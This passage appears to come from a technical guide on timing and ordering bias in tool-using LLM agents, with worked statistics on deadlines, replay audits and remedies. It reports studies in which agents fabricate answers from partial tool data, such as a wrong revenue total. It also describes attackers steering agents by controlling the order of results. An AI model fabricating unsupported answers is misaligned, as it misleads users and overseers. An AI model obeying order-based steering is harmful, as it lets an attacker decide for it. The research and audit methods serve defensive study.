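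The inputs had the largest and most consistent effect. When an email tool asked for `recipient_id` instead of `to`, models chose it over an otherwise identical tool in only 1% to 10% of trials. When the input was named `receiver`, they chose the tool in 35% to 51% of trials, which suggests that they took `recipient_id` to mean an account number rather than an email address. Models also chose a tool more often when its description explained the inputs.

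List position mattered most when the tools were otherwise hard to tell apart. When two tools for placing an order differed only in their names, all five models picked the first one listed in 92% to 100% of trials. A difference in what the tools could do outweighed position. When the user asked to copy in another recipient and only one tool allowed it, every model chose that tool in every valid trial, even when it was listed second.

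In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied seven older models and found that the best predictor of which tool a model chose was how closely the tool's description matched the request. The seven features they measured, which did not include response time, explained less than 40% of the variation. Familiarity also affected the choice. After extra training on text about one language-detection service, a small model chose it in 12.8% of trials, up from 0.6%. A well-known provider that happens to be fast could therefore receive more calls even if its speed has no effect on the model's choice.

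No published experiment appears to have varied a tool's response time, either in its description or in earlier calls, and measured how often a model then chose it, so it is not known whether models prefer fast tools. Researchers could test the effect of descriptions by offering a model two identical tools, one labelled "usually responds in 0.3 seconds" and the other "usually responds in 9 seconds", and swapping the labels and list positions between trials. To test the effect of experience, they would need to have the model use both tools first and include the duration of each call in the result, because the model would otherwise have no direct way to know which was faster.

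The closest evidence concerns offers rather than tools. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which some agents shopped on behalf of customers and others sent offers on behalf of businesses. The shopping agents accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and, in most cases, almost never accepted the third. By contrast, the order in which businesses appeared in search results hardly affected the strongest models.

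The researchers concluded that the agents were taking the first acceptable offer instead of comparing offers. This early commitment gives a fast business a large advantage, even though the agents have no preference for speed itself. An agent that waited for all three offers might show no such bias. *PriceBench* (2026), a test of how agents book travel and other services, makes this a basic check that a model must pass before the test measures its preferences for price or quality.

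### When the software chooses the fast source

A deployed agent may favour fast sources even if its model doesn't, because other software often makes the choice. When several companies offer the same service, such as web search, a program called a gateway can decide which one handles each call. Chu, Xiang and Zhang (2026), in *Latency-Quality Routing for Functionally Equivalent Tools in LLM Agents*, show how a reasonable-looking rule for this can go wrong. Let $u$ be the quality of a provider's answers and $\tau$ its delay, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A common rule gives each provider the score

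$$r = \alpha u - (1-\alpha)\tau$$

where $\alpha$ sets the importance of quality. With $\alpha = 0.4$, a very fast provider with a quality of only 0.1 scores 0.04. A slow provider with a quality of 0.65 scores −0.34, so the gateway sends the call to the poor one.

Chu and colleagues instead divide quality by a measure of time:

$$V = \frac{u}{1 + \tau/L}$$

Here $\tau$ is the delay in seconds and $L$ is the delay the developer considers acceptable. The poor provider now scores at most 0.1, however fast it is. The good one scores 0.325 if it takes exactly $L$. In tests on stored responses, the new rule improved accuracy by up to 18 percentage points on one set of questions where the providers differed greatly in quality.

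Some routers go further and treat a slow source as a broken one. *NetMCP* (2025), a system that chooses between tool servers according to network conditions, counted any delay above one second as an outage in its experiments. Under that rule, the supplier check would lose both the registry, which takes 2 seconds, and the court search.

### What a deadline leaves out

Every runtime needs a limit on waiting because a call can hang forever, which is one of the faults simulated in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026). But a deadline can remove one kind of evidence more often than another.

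Suppose the court search takes longer when it finds something, because it has more files to locate and load. The median response time is 9 seconds for suppliers without court judgments and 15 seconds for those with them. In both groups, the logarithm of the response time follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5. The share of searches that miss a deadline of $D$ seconds is then

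$$P(T > D) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\ln D - \ln m}{0.5}\right)$$

where $m$ is the median and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. With a deadline of 10 seconds, the fraction in brackets is 0.21 for suppliers without judgments and −0.81 for those with them. The runtime therefore loses about 42% of the clean searches and 79% of the adverse ones.

Suppose the company checks 1,000 suppliers, of which 100 have judgments against them. Searches miss the deadline for 79 of those 100 suppliers and for 375 of the other 900. Of the 546 searches that finish, 21 find a judgment, so about 4% of suppliers appear to have one when the true figure is 10%. An agent that treats a missing record as a clean one would overlook the judgments against 79 suppliers.

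Whether a record goes missing depends on what it contains, so checking more suppliers would not correct the error. If every search had the same 50% chance of failing, the company would have fewer records, but about 10% of them would still contain a judgment.

A missed deadline is therefore weak evidence against the supplier. It is 1.9 times as likely for a supplier with judgments as for one without, so a miss raises the chance of a judgment from 10% to 17%. The table shows the same calculation for other deadlines.

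| Deadline | Clean searches lost | Adverse searches lost | Chance of a judgment if the search misses the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 88% | 99% | 11% |
| 10 s | 42% | 79% | 17% |
| 20 s | 6% | 28% | 36% |
| 30 s | 1% | 8% | 53% |

A longer deadline loses far fewer records, but each lost record is more likely to involve a supplier with a judgment. With a limit of 30 seconds, an unfinished search is more likely than not to involve one. If the company treats these cases as clean, it makes its worst errors on the suppliers that most need attention.

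Trying again with the same time limit may not help. If the search is slow because the supplier has a large file, the second attempt will be slow too. Even if the response times of the two attempts were independent, two attempts would still lose 63% of the adverse records and only 17% of the clean ones.

These response times are invented, and the bias can also go in the opposite direction. If a search stops at the first judgment it finds, it would finish sooner for suppliers with judgments, so a timeout would make it slightly more likely that a supplier has none. A developer has to measure how response times relate to content in the actual source before drawing a conclusion from a timeout.

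### What agents do with missing and partial data

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, and caused one of nine kinds of tool fault. Each task had another route to the correct answer. The researchers sorted the final answers into correct ones, honest failures and fabrications, which are wrong or unsupported answers that the agent presents as fact.

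| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

Partial data caused the most fabrication in every agent. In this study, fabrications could include false claims based on real data. In one case, a tool returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750. The agent added the rows it had correctly, and nothing in the result showed that the rest were missing.

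The 38.3% covers all runs that the researchers assigned to the partial-data fault. In 84 of the 307 runs where the fault occurred, it changed nothing, for instance because the result had only one row. The rate is therefore probably higher among agents that received incomplete data.

A second experiment changed only what the failed tool returned. Agents fabricated information in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned partial data, and in 16.0% when it explicitly refused. They also answered correctly more often after a refusal (60.5% against 42.0%), although it gave them less information. Agents that knew they had no data probably looked for another way to get it, while partial data gave them no apparent reason to look.

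A result that misses a deadline can resemble either case. The timeouts in this study came with an error message, and 60% of those runs ended in a correct answer. If a runtime drops the court record without reporting an error, the agent has three results that look complete, which is closer to the sales table with half its rows.

Telling the agent to be honest does not solve this, because an agent can't report a gap it hasn't noticed. An instruction never to invent data reduced fabrication across all faults from 17.3% to 13.7%, but with partial data the rate went from 38% to 40%.

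Kaynar and colleagues also used a second, stronger model to watch for errors and added code that checked the answer against the tool results. This reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% with partial data. The second model intervened only after a visible error, so it never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with partial data. The wrong total also passed the code's check, because it followed correctly from the rows that the agent had received.

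### Labelling results and refreshing old ones

The runtime often knows things that the model doesn't, such as whether a result came from a cache or whether a search timed out. It should write this next to each result. For the supplier check, with a 10-second deadline, the labels might look like this:

| Source | Status | Retrieved | Date of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company registry | Complete | 5 December, 10:00 | 4 December |
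| Court-record search | No result; stopped after 10 s | – | – |
| News service | Partial; 20 of 57 articles | 5 December, 10:00 | 1–5 December |
| Company profile | Complete; from cache | 28 November, 16:20 | 3 March |

Missing results need their own entry. "No judgments found" and "search did not finish" should never look the same, and a blank space is too easy to read as good news.

*Partial results* need a count, such as "20 of 57 articles", to indicate that the model can request more. The runtime can add this count only if the tool reports a total, so a developer should check that it does.

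*Cached results* need two dates, one for when the page was retrieved and one for when its text was written. The profile above was retrieved a week before the agent read it, but its text dates from March. If the runtime recorded only the retrieval time, fetching the page again would make the March text look new, and a model that favours recent evidence could give it too much weight. The content date can also mislead, because a 2023 judgment may still matter more than a profile from last week. The prompt should therefore explain that a newer document doesn't cancel an older one about a different event.

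The evidence for these labels is indirect. Kaynar and colleagues compared partial data with a refusal, not with partial data that carried a warning. Carletti and colleagues found that models used dates better than signs of unreliability, but only in small models. Labels take little effort to add and give the model information it would otherwise lack, but a developer should test whether the agent acts on them.

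The runtime, rather than the model, should decide when to refresh a cached result. For routine work, the half-life formula shows that a cache can reuse a page for about 15% of its half-life while keeping the chance of a change below 10%. That is roughly two and a half days for company facts and a little over two hours for news. Before a consequential decision, such as approving the supplier or paying a deposit, the runtime should fetch a new copy of every cached result that could change the decision, whatever its age.

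Refreshing a cached page usually means fetching all of it again. Web servers can in principle confirm that a page hasn't changed without resending it, but Mansoor and colleagues found that only 11.3% did so, and that the request took 565 milliseconds on average. The refresh also has to bypass the cache, or it will return the old copy. *Local-Splitter* (2026), a study of ways to cut the cost of coding agents, describes a "do not cache" flag for sensitive requests, which would suit a court search before a payment. Once the new copy arrives, it should replace the old one in the prompt so that the model has only one version to use.

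A missed deadline should not release an action that was waiting for the result. If the court search times out, the runtime can retry the search with a longer limit or pass the case to a person, but the deposit should stay on hold. Otherwise the suppliers with the slowest searches would face the least scrutiny, and in the example those suppliers more often have judgments against them.

Labels can't show an error that the runtime hasn't detected. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tests agents with a fault where a tool returns a correctly formatted number that is 20% to 60% away from the true value. Such a result would carry the label "complete" and today's date. To catch the error, the agent needs a second source. For example, it could check the revenue figure in a supplier's profile against the supplier's filed accounts.

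## Auditing an agent for timing bias

An audit for timing bias measures which orders of evidence occur in live use, how much each order changes the agent's decisions, and what happens when the agent acts before all results have arrived. No single test covers all three, so the audit takes five steps.

| Step | What changes | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Log live requests | Nothing | How often each order occurs |
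| 2. Freeze real tool results | Nothing | Whether a replay reproduces the original input |
| 3. Replay the results in different orders | The order of the results | Order sensitivity |
| 4. Let the agent decide early or late | How many results it has when it decides | The effect of early commitment |
| 5. Delay live tools at random | Response times | The total effect in the working system |

### What a log can and can't show

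The audit starts with a few hundred live requests, logged with the fields described earlier. The sample should cover busy and quiet hours, and periods just after someone empties the cache, because an empty cache can make the fastest source slow. Suppose that in 190 of 200 supplier checks, the cached profile came before the court record in the prompt. That is 95%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 91% to 97%.

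If an auditor compares decisions in the same log, differences between suppliers can look like an effect of order. Suppose the agent approved 80% of suppliers when the profile came first and 45% when the court record did. Order might explain the gap. But well-known companies are more likely to have a cached profile, because other people look them up often, and they may also be sounder on average. An agent that ignored order would then still approve a larger share of the suppliers whose profiles came first.

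*CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) shows that comparing citation rates by position can overstate the effect of position. An agent running on GPT-5.4 searched the web to answer everyday questions, and each search returned five pages. The agent's answers cited 85.1% of the pages that first appeared at the top of the results and 42.8% of those that first appeared in fifth place, a gap of 42.3 percentage points. But search engines put better pages first, so the researchers separated position from quality by finding pairs of pages from the same search that supported the same fact. They swapped the two pages, left the rest of the conversation unchanged, and had the model write a new answer. Across 113 pairs, the higher position raised a page's chance of being cited by 7.9 percentage points. Across another 56 pairs, held back to check the result, the difference was 0.0 points.

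The 42.3-point gap slightly overstates the contrast because it compares pages four places apart, while the swapped pages were about two places apart on average. Applying the observed citation rates to the swapped pairs' positions gives an expected gap of about 20 points. Position would then account for roughly two fifths of that gap in the main test and none of it in the second. The two results may differ because the main test used rewritten versions of some pages.

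A log can show how often each order occurs, but a developer needs a controlled replay to isolate the effect of order, because fast and slow sources may also differ in quality, just as high-ranked and low-ranked pages do.

### Freezing real tool results

For the replay, the developer saves everything the model read in a sample of live requests, including the prompt, the tool definitions, the calls and the full text of every result. The sample should be random, or at least chosen without looking at the agent's decisions. Picking cases whose decisions seemed easy to change would exaggerate the average effect. Selvam and Ghosh selected their pairs without seeing how the pages ranked or whether the agent had cited them.

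The next task is to rebuild the original prompt from the saved results and confirm that it matches word for word. Every reordered prompt should then contain the same results, which a program can check by comparing a cryptographic fingerprint of each result. Selvam and Ghosh ran a similar check before every model call that would have stopped the trial after any unintended change, and all 452 trials passed.

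Saved text is enough to replay tools that only look things up, but tools that change something are harder to replay because they depend on data that may not appear in their output. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran the exact code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone, email and music apps. With the original settings, 42 runs matched the originals in printed output, database changes and test results. When they reset the random-number generator before every step, 68 matched.

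Most of the mismatches did not affect the final data. Of the 29 runs that failed under the original settings, 25 printed different text because login tokens expired at different times. Of those 25, 24 still ended with the right database and one ran out of time. The other four runs printed the right text but ended with different data. Because a replay can match in one respect and fail in another, an audit should state which parts it compared.

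Even when two copies of a run match fully, they can differ in a way that matters later. In one case, Liu and Lu rebuilt the same run in two ways and got identical databases. They then made the same password-reset request in both, and the responses matched, but the apps stored different reset codes because their random-number generators had reached different points.

Ready-made replay tools may not record the order of results. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool that saves the input and output of each model call and tool call, then replays some of them while new code handles the rest. It does not capture tool calls that run at the same time. Its safety check counts how often each tool ran, so it would not detect a change in the order of the calls. A developer who uses such a tool for a timing audit has to separately save when each call finished and where its result appeared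 in the prompt.

### Replaying the results in different orders

With four results, a developer can test all 24 orders. Six results have 720 possible orders, so Ren and colleagues used eight: the original, the five that swap two adjacent results, one that moves the second half to the front, and the reverse. Any selection should include the order that occurs most often in live use.

Each order needs several runs to show how much the answers vary when the order stays the same. Selvam and Ghosh had GPT-5.4 write 120 answers a second time from the same text. In 18 of them, or 15%, the model changed whether it cited the page the researchers were tracking. With a model like this, single runs in two orders would differ on this about 15% of the time even if order had no effect.

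Setting the model's temperature to zero, which makes it always pick the most likely next word, does not reliably remove this variation. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) restarted software-repair runs partway through, with the same model and the temperature at zero. A model with 14 billion parameters repeated its original actions exactly in about half of the restarts. A model with 4 billion, which used a different compressed number format, departed from its original actions in 90% to 96% of restarts. Shah (2026) notes in *Causal Agent Replay* that some current models don't accept a temperature setting.

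A timing audit also needs new runs in the original order, as a baseline for the other orders. Shah uses a similar rerun, called a "null intervention", in which the same model makes a decision again with nothing else changed, to measure how much the outcome depends on that decision. Suppose the agent approves a supplier in 90% of runs whatever the order, but the live log records a rejection. If the developer compared the reordered runs only with that log, the order would seem to have changed the decision in 90% of them. Runs in different orders should also alternate over the same period, since a provider may update a hosted model during the audit.

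### Measures of order sensitivity

The simplest measure is the *target-selection rate*, the share of runs in a given order that end in a chosen decision. Moafi and Vashagh use it to measure steering. In symbols,

$$\rho(\pi) = \frac{K_\pi}{R_\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the order, $R_\pi$ is the number of runs in that order, and $K_\pi$ is how many of them end in the chosen decision, such as approving the supplier. The effect of reordering is the difference between the rates for two orders.

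This measure misses changes among the other decisions. Suppose one order leads to 50% approvals and 50% rejections, and another to 50% approvals and 50% referrals to a human reviewer. The approval rate is the same for both orders, even though the order affects the decisions.

*Disagreement* covers every kind of decision. It is the chance that two separate runs end differently, and it has one value for runs in the same order and another for runs in different orders:

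$$\delta_{\text{within}} = \Pr[Y \neq Y' \mid \text{same order}], \qquad \delta_{\text{between}} = \Pr[Y \neq Y' \mid \text{different orders}]$$

The first value measures same-order variation. Subtracting it from the second gives the excess disagreement, which is the part that comes from order. With two orders and two possible decisions, and approval rates of $p_1$ and $p_2$, the excess has a simple form:

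$$\delta_{\text{between}} - \delta_{\text{within}} = (p_1 - p_2)^2$$

The excess disagreement is the square of the difference in approval rates, so a difference of 10 points adds only 1 point of disagreement. An excess close to zero therefore does not rule out a shift that would matter to suppliers.

*Mutual information* measures how much knowing the order helps to predict the decision. It depends on entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits, where one bit is the unpredictability of a fair coin toss:

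$$I(\Pi;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid \Pi), \qquad H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the decision when the order is unknown, and $H(Y \mid \Pi)$ is its average entropy when the order is known. If order has no effect, the two are equal and the mutual information is zero. In the example with referrals, $H(Y)$ is 1.5 bits and $H(Y \mid \Pi)$ is 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0.5 bits even though the approval rate did not change.

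### A worked example

Suppose the agent reads only two results, the profile and the court record, and the developer runs one supplier 20 times in each order.

| Order | Approved | Rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile first | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| Court record first | 9 | 11 | 45% |

Two runs with the profile first disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, and two runs with the court record first disagree with probability 2 × 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.495, so the average for runs in the same order is 0.4075. Two runs in different orders disagree with probability 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.53. This is 0.1225 above the same-order average, which equals the square of the difference in approval rates, 0.35.

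That figure is a little high because it was calculated as if the observed rates were exact. Comparing every pair of different runs raises the within-order figure to 0.429 and lowers the excess to 0.101.

The overall approval rate is 25 out of 40, or 62.5%, which gives an entropy of 0.954 bits. The entropy is 0.722 bits with the profile first and 0.993 bits with the court record first, an average of 0.857 bits. The mutual information is the difference between 0.954 and 0.857, about 0.10 bits.

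Estimated mutual information is nearly always above zero, because chance alone makes the orders look slightly different. With 40 runs, two orders and two decisions, the estimate would average about 0.02 bits if order had no effect. A developer can measure this chance level by shuffling the order labels among the runs many times and recalculating the estimate each time. Moafi and Vashagh used 999 shuffles in their tree-planting task. They first measured 0.15 bits for GPT-5.6 Terra. Shuffled labels would produce about half of that on average, but chance could not easily explain the rest.

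Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if order made no difference. It holds the totals fixed at 25 approvals and 15 rejections and covers every way of dividing them between the two orders. The result here is about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

This is weak evidence. If one of the 16 approvals had been a rejection, the p-value would have been about 0.105. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 5 to 58 points, so the true effect for this supplier might be negligible or large enough to decide most cases.

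### How many runs and how many cases

The number of runs needed depends on the smallest effect worth finding. The table shows roughly how many runs each order needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 0.05 level, assuming one approval rate is as far above 50% as the other is below it.

| True difference in approval rate | Runs per order |
|---|---|
| 50 points | 16 |
| 35 points | 34 |
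| 20 points | 105 |
| 10 points | 410 |

Twenty runs per order are enough to detect only very large effects, so finding no bias in a test of that size is weak evidence against a 20-point bias.

When an audit tests many orders or models, some comparisons will look significant by luck. With 16 independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 56%. To account for this, Holm's correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on. In the main test by Selvam and Ghosh, the correction raised the p-value for the 7.9-point effect of position from 0.035 to 0.350. In the supplier example, adding just one test with a larger p-value would raise the original p-value from 0.048 to 0.097.

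An order that a developer picks for its large effect also needs a fresh set of runs, as in the tree-planting task.

All 40 runs in the example concern one supplier, so they say nothing about the others. To estimate the average effect across suppliers, it is usually better to test more suppliers than to repeat each one more often. In their test of how a page's formatting affects citations, Selvam and Ghosh estimated that random variation between answers made up 45% of the variance in their results for individual questions. Real differences between the questions made up the rest. By their figures, the variance of an average over $N$ questions with $k$ repeats each would be

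$$\frac{0.062 + 0.050/k}{N}$$

With a budget of 100 sets of runs, testing 100 questions once each gives a standard error of 3.3 points, while testing 20 questions five times each gives 6.0 points. Some repeats are still necessary to measure the random variation. Selvam and Ghosh repeated 30 of their 89 groups of questions, which is a sensible compromise.

Confidence intervals should also treat the supplier as the unit. Treating the 40 runs of one supplier as 40 independent suppliers would make the interval far too narrow. Ren and colleagues drew whole questions at random, with all their orders and repeats, and recalculated the result 10,000 times.

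### Testing early commitment separately

To test how the agent behaves when it acts on part of the evidence, the developer changes how many results the agent has when it decides, since replaying complete sets of results can't test this. In the supplier check, the agent would decide with the three results available after two seconds in one set of runs, and with all four in another. The results should appear in the same fixed order in both sets, so that reading order doesn't add to the difference.

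Comparing final decisions isn't enough, because two runs can reach the same decision on different evidence. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, ran agents several times on the same data problems. One agent, using Claude Sonnet 4, made the same decision in all three runs for 84% of cases but called the same tools in the same order for only 26%. For one faulty price record, all three runs ended in a decision to quarantine it, but only one included a call to the tool that alerts a person.

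The *Jaccard distance* measures how far two sets of retrieved documents differ:

$$d(A,B) = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The numerator counts the documents that both runs found, and the denominator counts those that at least one run found. If two runs each find four documents, three of them in common, they find five different documents in total, and the distance is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. A run that answers without searching has an empty set, and two empty sets have a distance of zero. A crashed run should be treated as missing data, not as an empty set.

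To isolate the effect of timing, Ren and colleagues subtract same-order variation in a *matched contrast*. For two orders $\pi$ and $\sigma$, with two repeats of each, it is

$$\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[d(x_{\pi 1},x_{\sigma 2}) + d(x_{\pi 2},x_{\sigma 1})\right] - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[d(x_{\pi 1},x_{\pi 2}) + d(x_{\sigma 1},x_{\sigma 2})\right]$$

where $x_{\pi 1}$ is what the first repeat in order $\pi$ retrieved. Suppose two runs in the same order share three of their four documents, as above, and two runs in different orders share only two. The distance between different orders is then 1 − 2/6, or about 0.67, and the contrast is 0.67 − 0.40 = 0.27. Changing the order adds 27 points of disagreement to what repetition alone produces.

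The formula never compares the first repeat in one order with the first repeat in the other, because both runs had the same marker in the prompt. Each repeat had its own marker, and the researchers used the same two markers in every order. Runs that share a marker might resemble each other for that reason alone. Suppose such runs differed by 10 points and all other runs by 20. If the first half of the formula mixed the two kinds of comparison equally, the contrast would be −5 points even when order had no effect.

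An agent that decides early may search for something that no earlier run requested, so there is no saved result to return. Playing back the rest of an old run doesn't solve this. When Gonuguntla switched to a different model early in a run, the new model's first action differed from the logged one in about three quarters of cases, and only 3% to 8% of the later logged steps still applied. These figures don't apply to reordering the evidence, which is a smaller change than replacing the model, but any run that makes a new search has still diverged from the log.

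The replay therefore needs a rule for new requests, as Khatchadourian also points out. A frozen search index, like the one Ren and colleagues used, can answer any query. Without one, the runtime can send a new query to the live source, save the result and reuse it when another run makes the same query. Returning "no results" to every unknown query would be a bad choice for the supplier check, because an empty result would look like a clean record.

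### Delaying tools in live runs

Replays leave out much of what happens in a working system, including caches, retries, deadlines and interference between tools. Controlled delivery is easy to repeat but may not match real arrivals, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge of their benchmark. The last step is therefore to slow down real tools at random and see whether the agent's decisions change.

A developer can add delays deliberately, since waiting for natural slowdowns would take too long. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) reports that many faults are too rare or too dependent on timing to reproduce by waiting. The delay can be added to network traffic with an emulator such as NetEm, or to the tool call itself, where the tests in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* introduce timing failures. Delaying the tool call makes it easier to slow one source without affecting the others.

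For the supplier check, the runtime could delay the profile by half a second in a randomly chosen half of requests. In those requests, the profile would arrive at 520 milliseconds instead of 20, after the news result at 300. A much longer delay could make the profile miss the deadline. The log should record when this happens, because losing the profile is a different effect from changing the order.

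The developer should compare requests by whether they were assigned the delay, not by the final order of the results. Because the delay is assigned at random, the two groups contain similar suppliers. The final order also depends on how fast the other sources were, and a court search may run slowly because the supplier has many judgments against it. Grouping requests by final order would therefore mix differences between suppliers with the effect of order, which is what made the log misleading.

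Adding delays to live requests also tests whether the replay captured every effect of timing. Suppose that swapping the profile and the news in the replay changes the approval rate by 10 points, and that the added delay causes this swap in 90% of live requests. The approval rate in the live test should then change by about 9 points. If it changes by 25, timing is also affecting the agent in some other way, perhaps because the agent starts its assessment before the profile arrives.

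Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, built a tool that pauses an agent at chosen points and marks each pause in its log, so a developer can line up delayed and normal runs. They added a single one-second pause to agents working on 30 programming tasks. In a simple demonstration with two agents, pausing the first model call lengthened the run by about one second. In ChatDev, a larger team of agents that writes software, the same pause lengthened the run by an average of 48 seconds and a median of 14.

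A few very long runs must account for much of that average. ChatDev's agents can also take a different number of steps each time, so some of the extra time may be due to chance. Live tests therefore need many undelayed runs over the same period.

These runs should not affect real suppliers. A copy of the agent can process the same requests with payments and emails switched off, or with those tools connected to a test system, as Chawla and Koul recommend for any destructive tool that runs during a replay.

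### From order sensitivity to live bias

Order sensitivity matters in practice only if some orders occur more often than others. Step 1 gives the frequency of each order, step 3 gives the approval rate in each, and multiplying the two leads to a measure of the bias in live use:

$$B = \sum_{\pi}\left(f(\pi) - \frac{1}{n!}\right)\rho(\pi)$$

Here $f(\pi)$ is the share of live requests in which the model reads the results in order $\pi$, $n$ is the number of results, and $1/n!$ is the share each order would have if all orders were equally likely. This measure is derived here from the two quantities and is not an established statistic.

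In the worked example, suppose the profile comes first in 95% of live requests. With two results, each order would have a share of 50% if the order were random, so

$$B = (0.95 - 0.5)\times 0.80 + (0.05 - 0.5)\times 0.45 = 0.1575$$

Live timing raises the approval rate by 15.75 points, from 62.5% to 78.25%. If the profile came first in only 60% of requests, the same model would have a bias of 3.5 points, and with an even split it would have none. Because the replay results are uncertain, the confidence interval for the bias runs from about 2 to 26 points, even if the profile comes first in exactly 95% of live requests.

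The frequencies must describe the order of the results in the prompt, which may differ from the order in which the tools finished.

With many suppliers, the developer should calculate the bias for each one and then average. Multiplying the average frequencies by the average approval rates would give the wrong result if some orders were more common for risky suppliers. A practical method is to replay each supplier several times in the order that occurred live and several times in random orders, then average the difference in approval rate across suppliers. Reporting how much the bias varies between suppliers is also useful, since a bias of +20 points for half of them and −20 for the others averages to zero.

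Random order is only a reference point, and the approval rate it produces may be wrong. In the example, live timing raises the approval rate from 62.5% to 78.25% of runs, which makes the agent right more often if the supplier is sound and wrong more often if the supplier is a bad risk. The measure covers only reading order, so the effects of early commitment and missed deadlines need to be measured separately.

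### How audits fail

Testing only one new order can miss a weakness, as it did with Terra in the tree-planting task. If testing every order is impractical, a random selection of orders is safer than a single reversal.

The result applies only to the model version, prompt and reasoning setting tested, so a developer should repeat step 3 after every upgrade.

Reordering the results can change their content by accident. Some runtimes shorten the last result when the prompt gets too long, so moving the court record to the end could cut off part of it. The auditor would then mistake the effect of missing text for an effect of order. Checking the fingerprints in the finished prompt, after any shortening, would catch this.

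*Leaking the original order.* If the results are numbered 1 to 4 by original arrival, the model can still see that order after the developer rearranges them. Selvam and Ghosh replaced such numbers with opaque codes. Finishing times also reveal the original order, for example when a result marked "9.04 seconds" appears before one marked "0.02 seconds". Moafi and Vashagh did not show their models these times. If the live agent does see them, the developer should test their effect separately.

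An audit can mislead if it runs each order too few times, or runs some orders more often than others. Some audits report how often all runs of a case agree, and this figure falls as the number of runs rises. Khatchadourian describes an agent that makes one decision 90% of the time and another 10%. Three runs all agree 73% of the time, but eight runs all agree 43% of the time. An order tested eight times would therefore look less stable than one tested three times, even if the agent behaved identically in both.

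When the program in Khatchadourian's experiments could not find a valid decision in a reply, it recorded a default decision, and the logs did not mark these cases. If a supplier audit counted unreadable replies as rejections, an order of evidence that led to longer or messier replies would seem to make the agent stricter.

Without known correct answers, an audit can show that order changes decisions but not which order leads to better ones. An agent that approves every supplier would pass every test of order sensitivity. The audit should therefore include past suppliers whose later record is known, and give the agent only the evidence that was available at the time of the decision. Recent or little-known companies are best, because a model may have read about a famous bankruptcy during training and reject that supplier whatever the tools return.

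## Fixing the order in which the model reads results

If an audit finds that order changes an agent's decisions, the developer can change how the runtime presents the results. Once all the results have arrived, the runtime can put them in a fixed order, shuffle them, run the model on several orders and take a vote, or have the model summarise each result separately before it decides. Each remedy stops response times from setting the order, but the model may remain just as sensitive to order.

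### Removing timing's control without removing the bias

In the audit's worked example, the agent approved a supplier in 80% of runs when it read the profile first and in 45% when it read the court record first. The approval rate depends on how the runtime orders the two results:

| Rule | Approval rate | Depends on response times? |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival order, with the profile first in 95% of requests | 78.25% | Yes |
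| Profile always first | 80% | No |
| Court record always first | 45% | No |
| Random order | 62.5% | No |

Under the last three rules, a slow server can no longer turn an approval into a rejection, and two suppliers with the same records have the same chance of approval. But the approval rates under the two fixed orders still differ by 35 points, so a developer who picks one also decides how lenient the agent will be.

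A fixed order makes the bias constant for any given set of evidence. A constant bias is easier to measure than one that changes with server load, but fixing the order does not remove it. Its size can still vary between suppliers because it depends on what their records contain.

### Waiting for every result and sorting

The simplest remedy combines wait-for-all delivery with a canonical order. Once every result has arrived or timed out, the runtime sorts the results and puts them in one prompt. This takes a single model call, but the agent has to wait for the slowest source.

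The sorting rule has to settle every tie. Suppose the supplier agent runs two court searches, one on the company and one on its parent, and the runtime sorts by tool name alone. Python's sort leaves tied items in their existing order, so if the runtime stored the results as they finished, the two court records stay in arrival order. Adding the text of each call's inputs to the sorting key prevents this:

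```python
RANK = {"court_search": 1, "registry": 2, "news": 3, "profile": 4}
results.sort(key=lambda r: (RANK[r.tool], r.inputs))
```

Moafi and Vashagh tested this remedy and the other three on the tree-planting task, with 30 runs per condition. They used the most effective attack order they had found for each model. With a canonical order, the attacker no longer controlled the sequence, but Gemini still chose the attacker's target in 60% of runs, compared with 37% without an attack or a defence.

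The order of the reports can't explain that increase, because the researchers used the natural order as the canonical order. They changed the format, so that Gemini read all four reports in one prompt instead of reading one per turn and recording a provisional decision after each.

The increase could also be chance. It was from 11 to 18 runs out of 30, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.12. In the main experiment, Gemini chose the target in 8 of 15 runs (53%) with the canonical order, close to its natural rate of 47%. A developer who switches to wait-for-all delivery should still compare decisions before and after the change, even if the order of the results stays the same.

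### A fresh random order

The runtime can instead shuffle the results before each decision. This also takes one model call if all the results go into a single prompt, and an attacker gains nothing by delaying a tool.

Randomising the order can lead a model to a choice it would not otherwise make. Qwen3 never chose the equity programme in the natural order, but it did so in 40% of runs with random orders, because about half of the 24 orders lead it to that choice. In a separate test, random orders led to the same choice in 7 of 30 runs.

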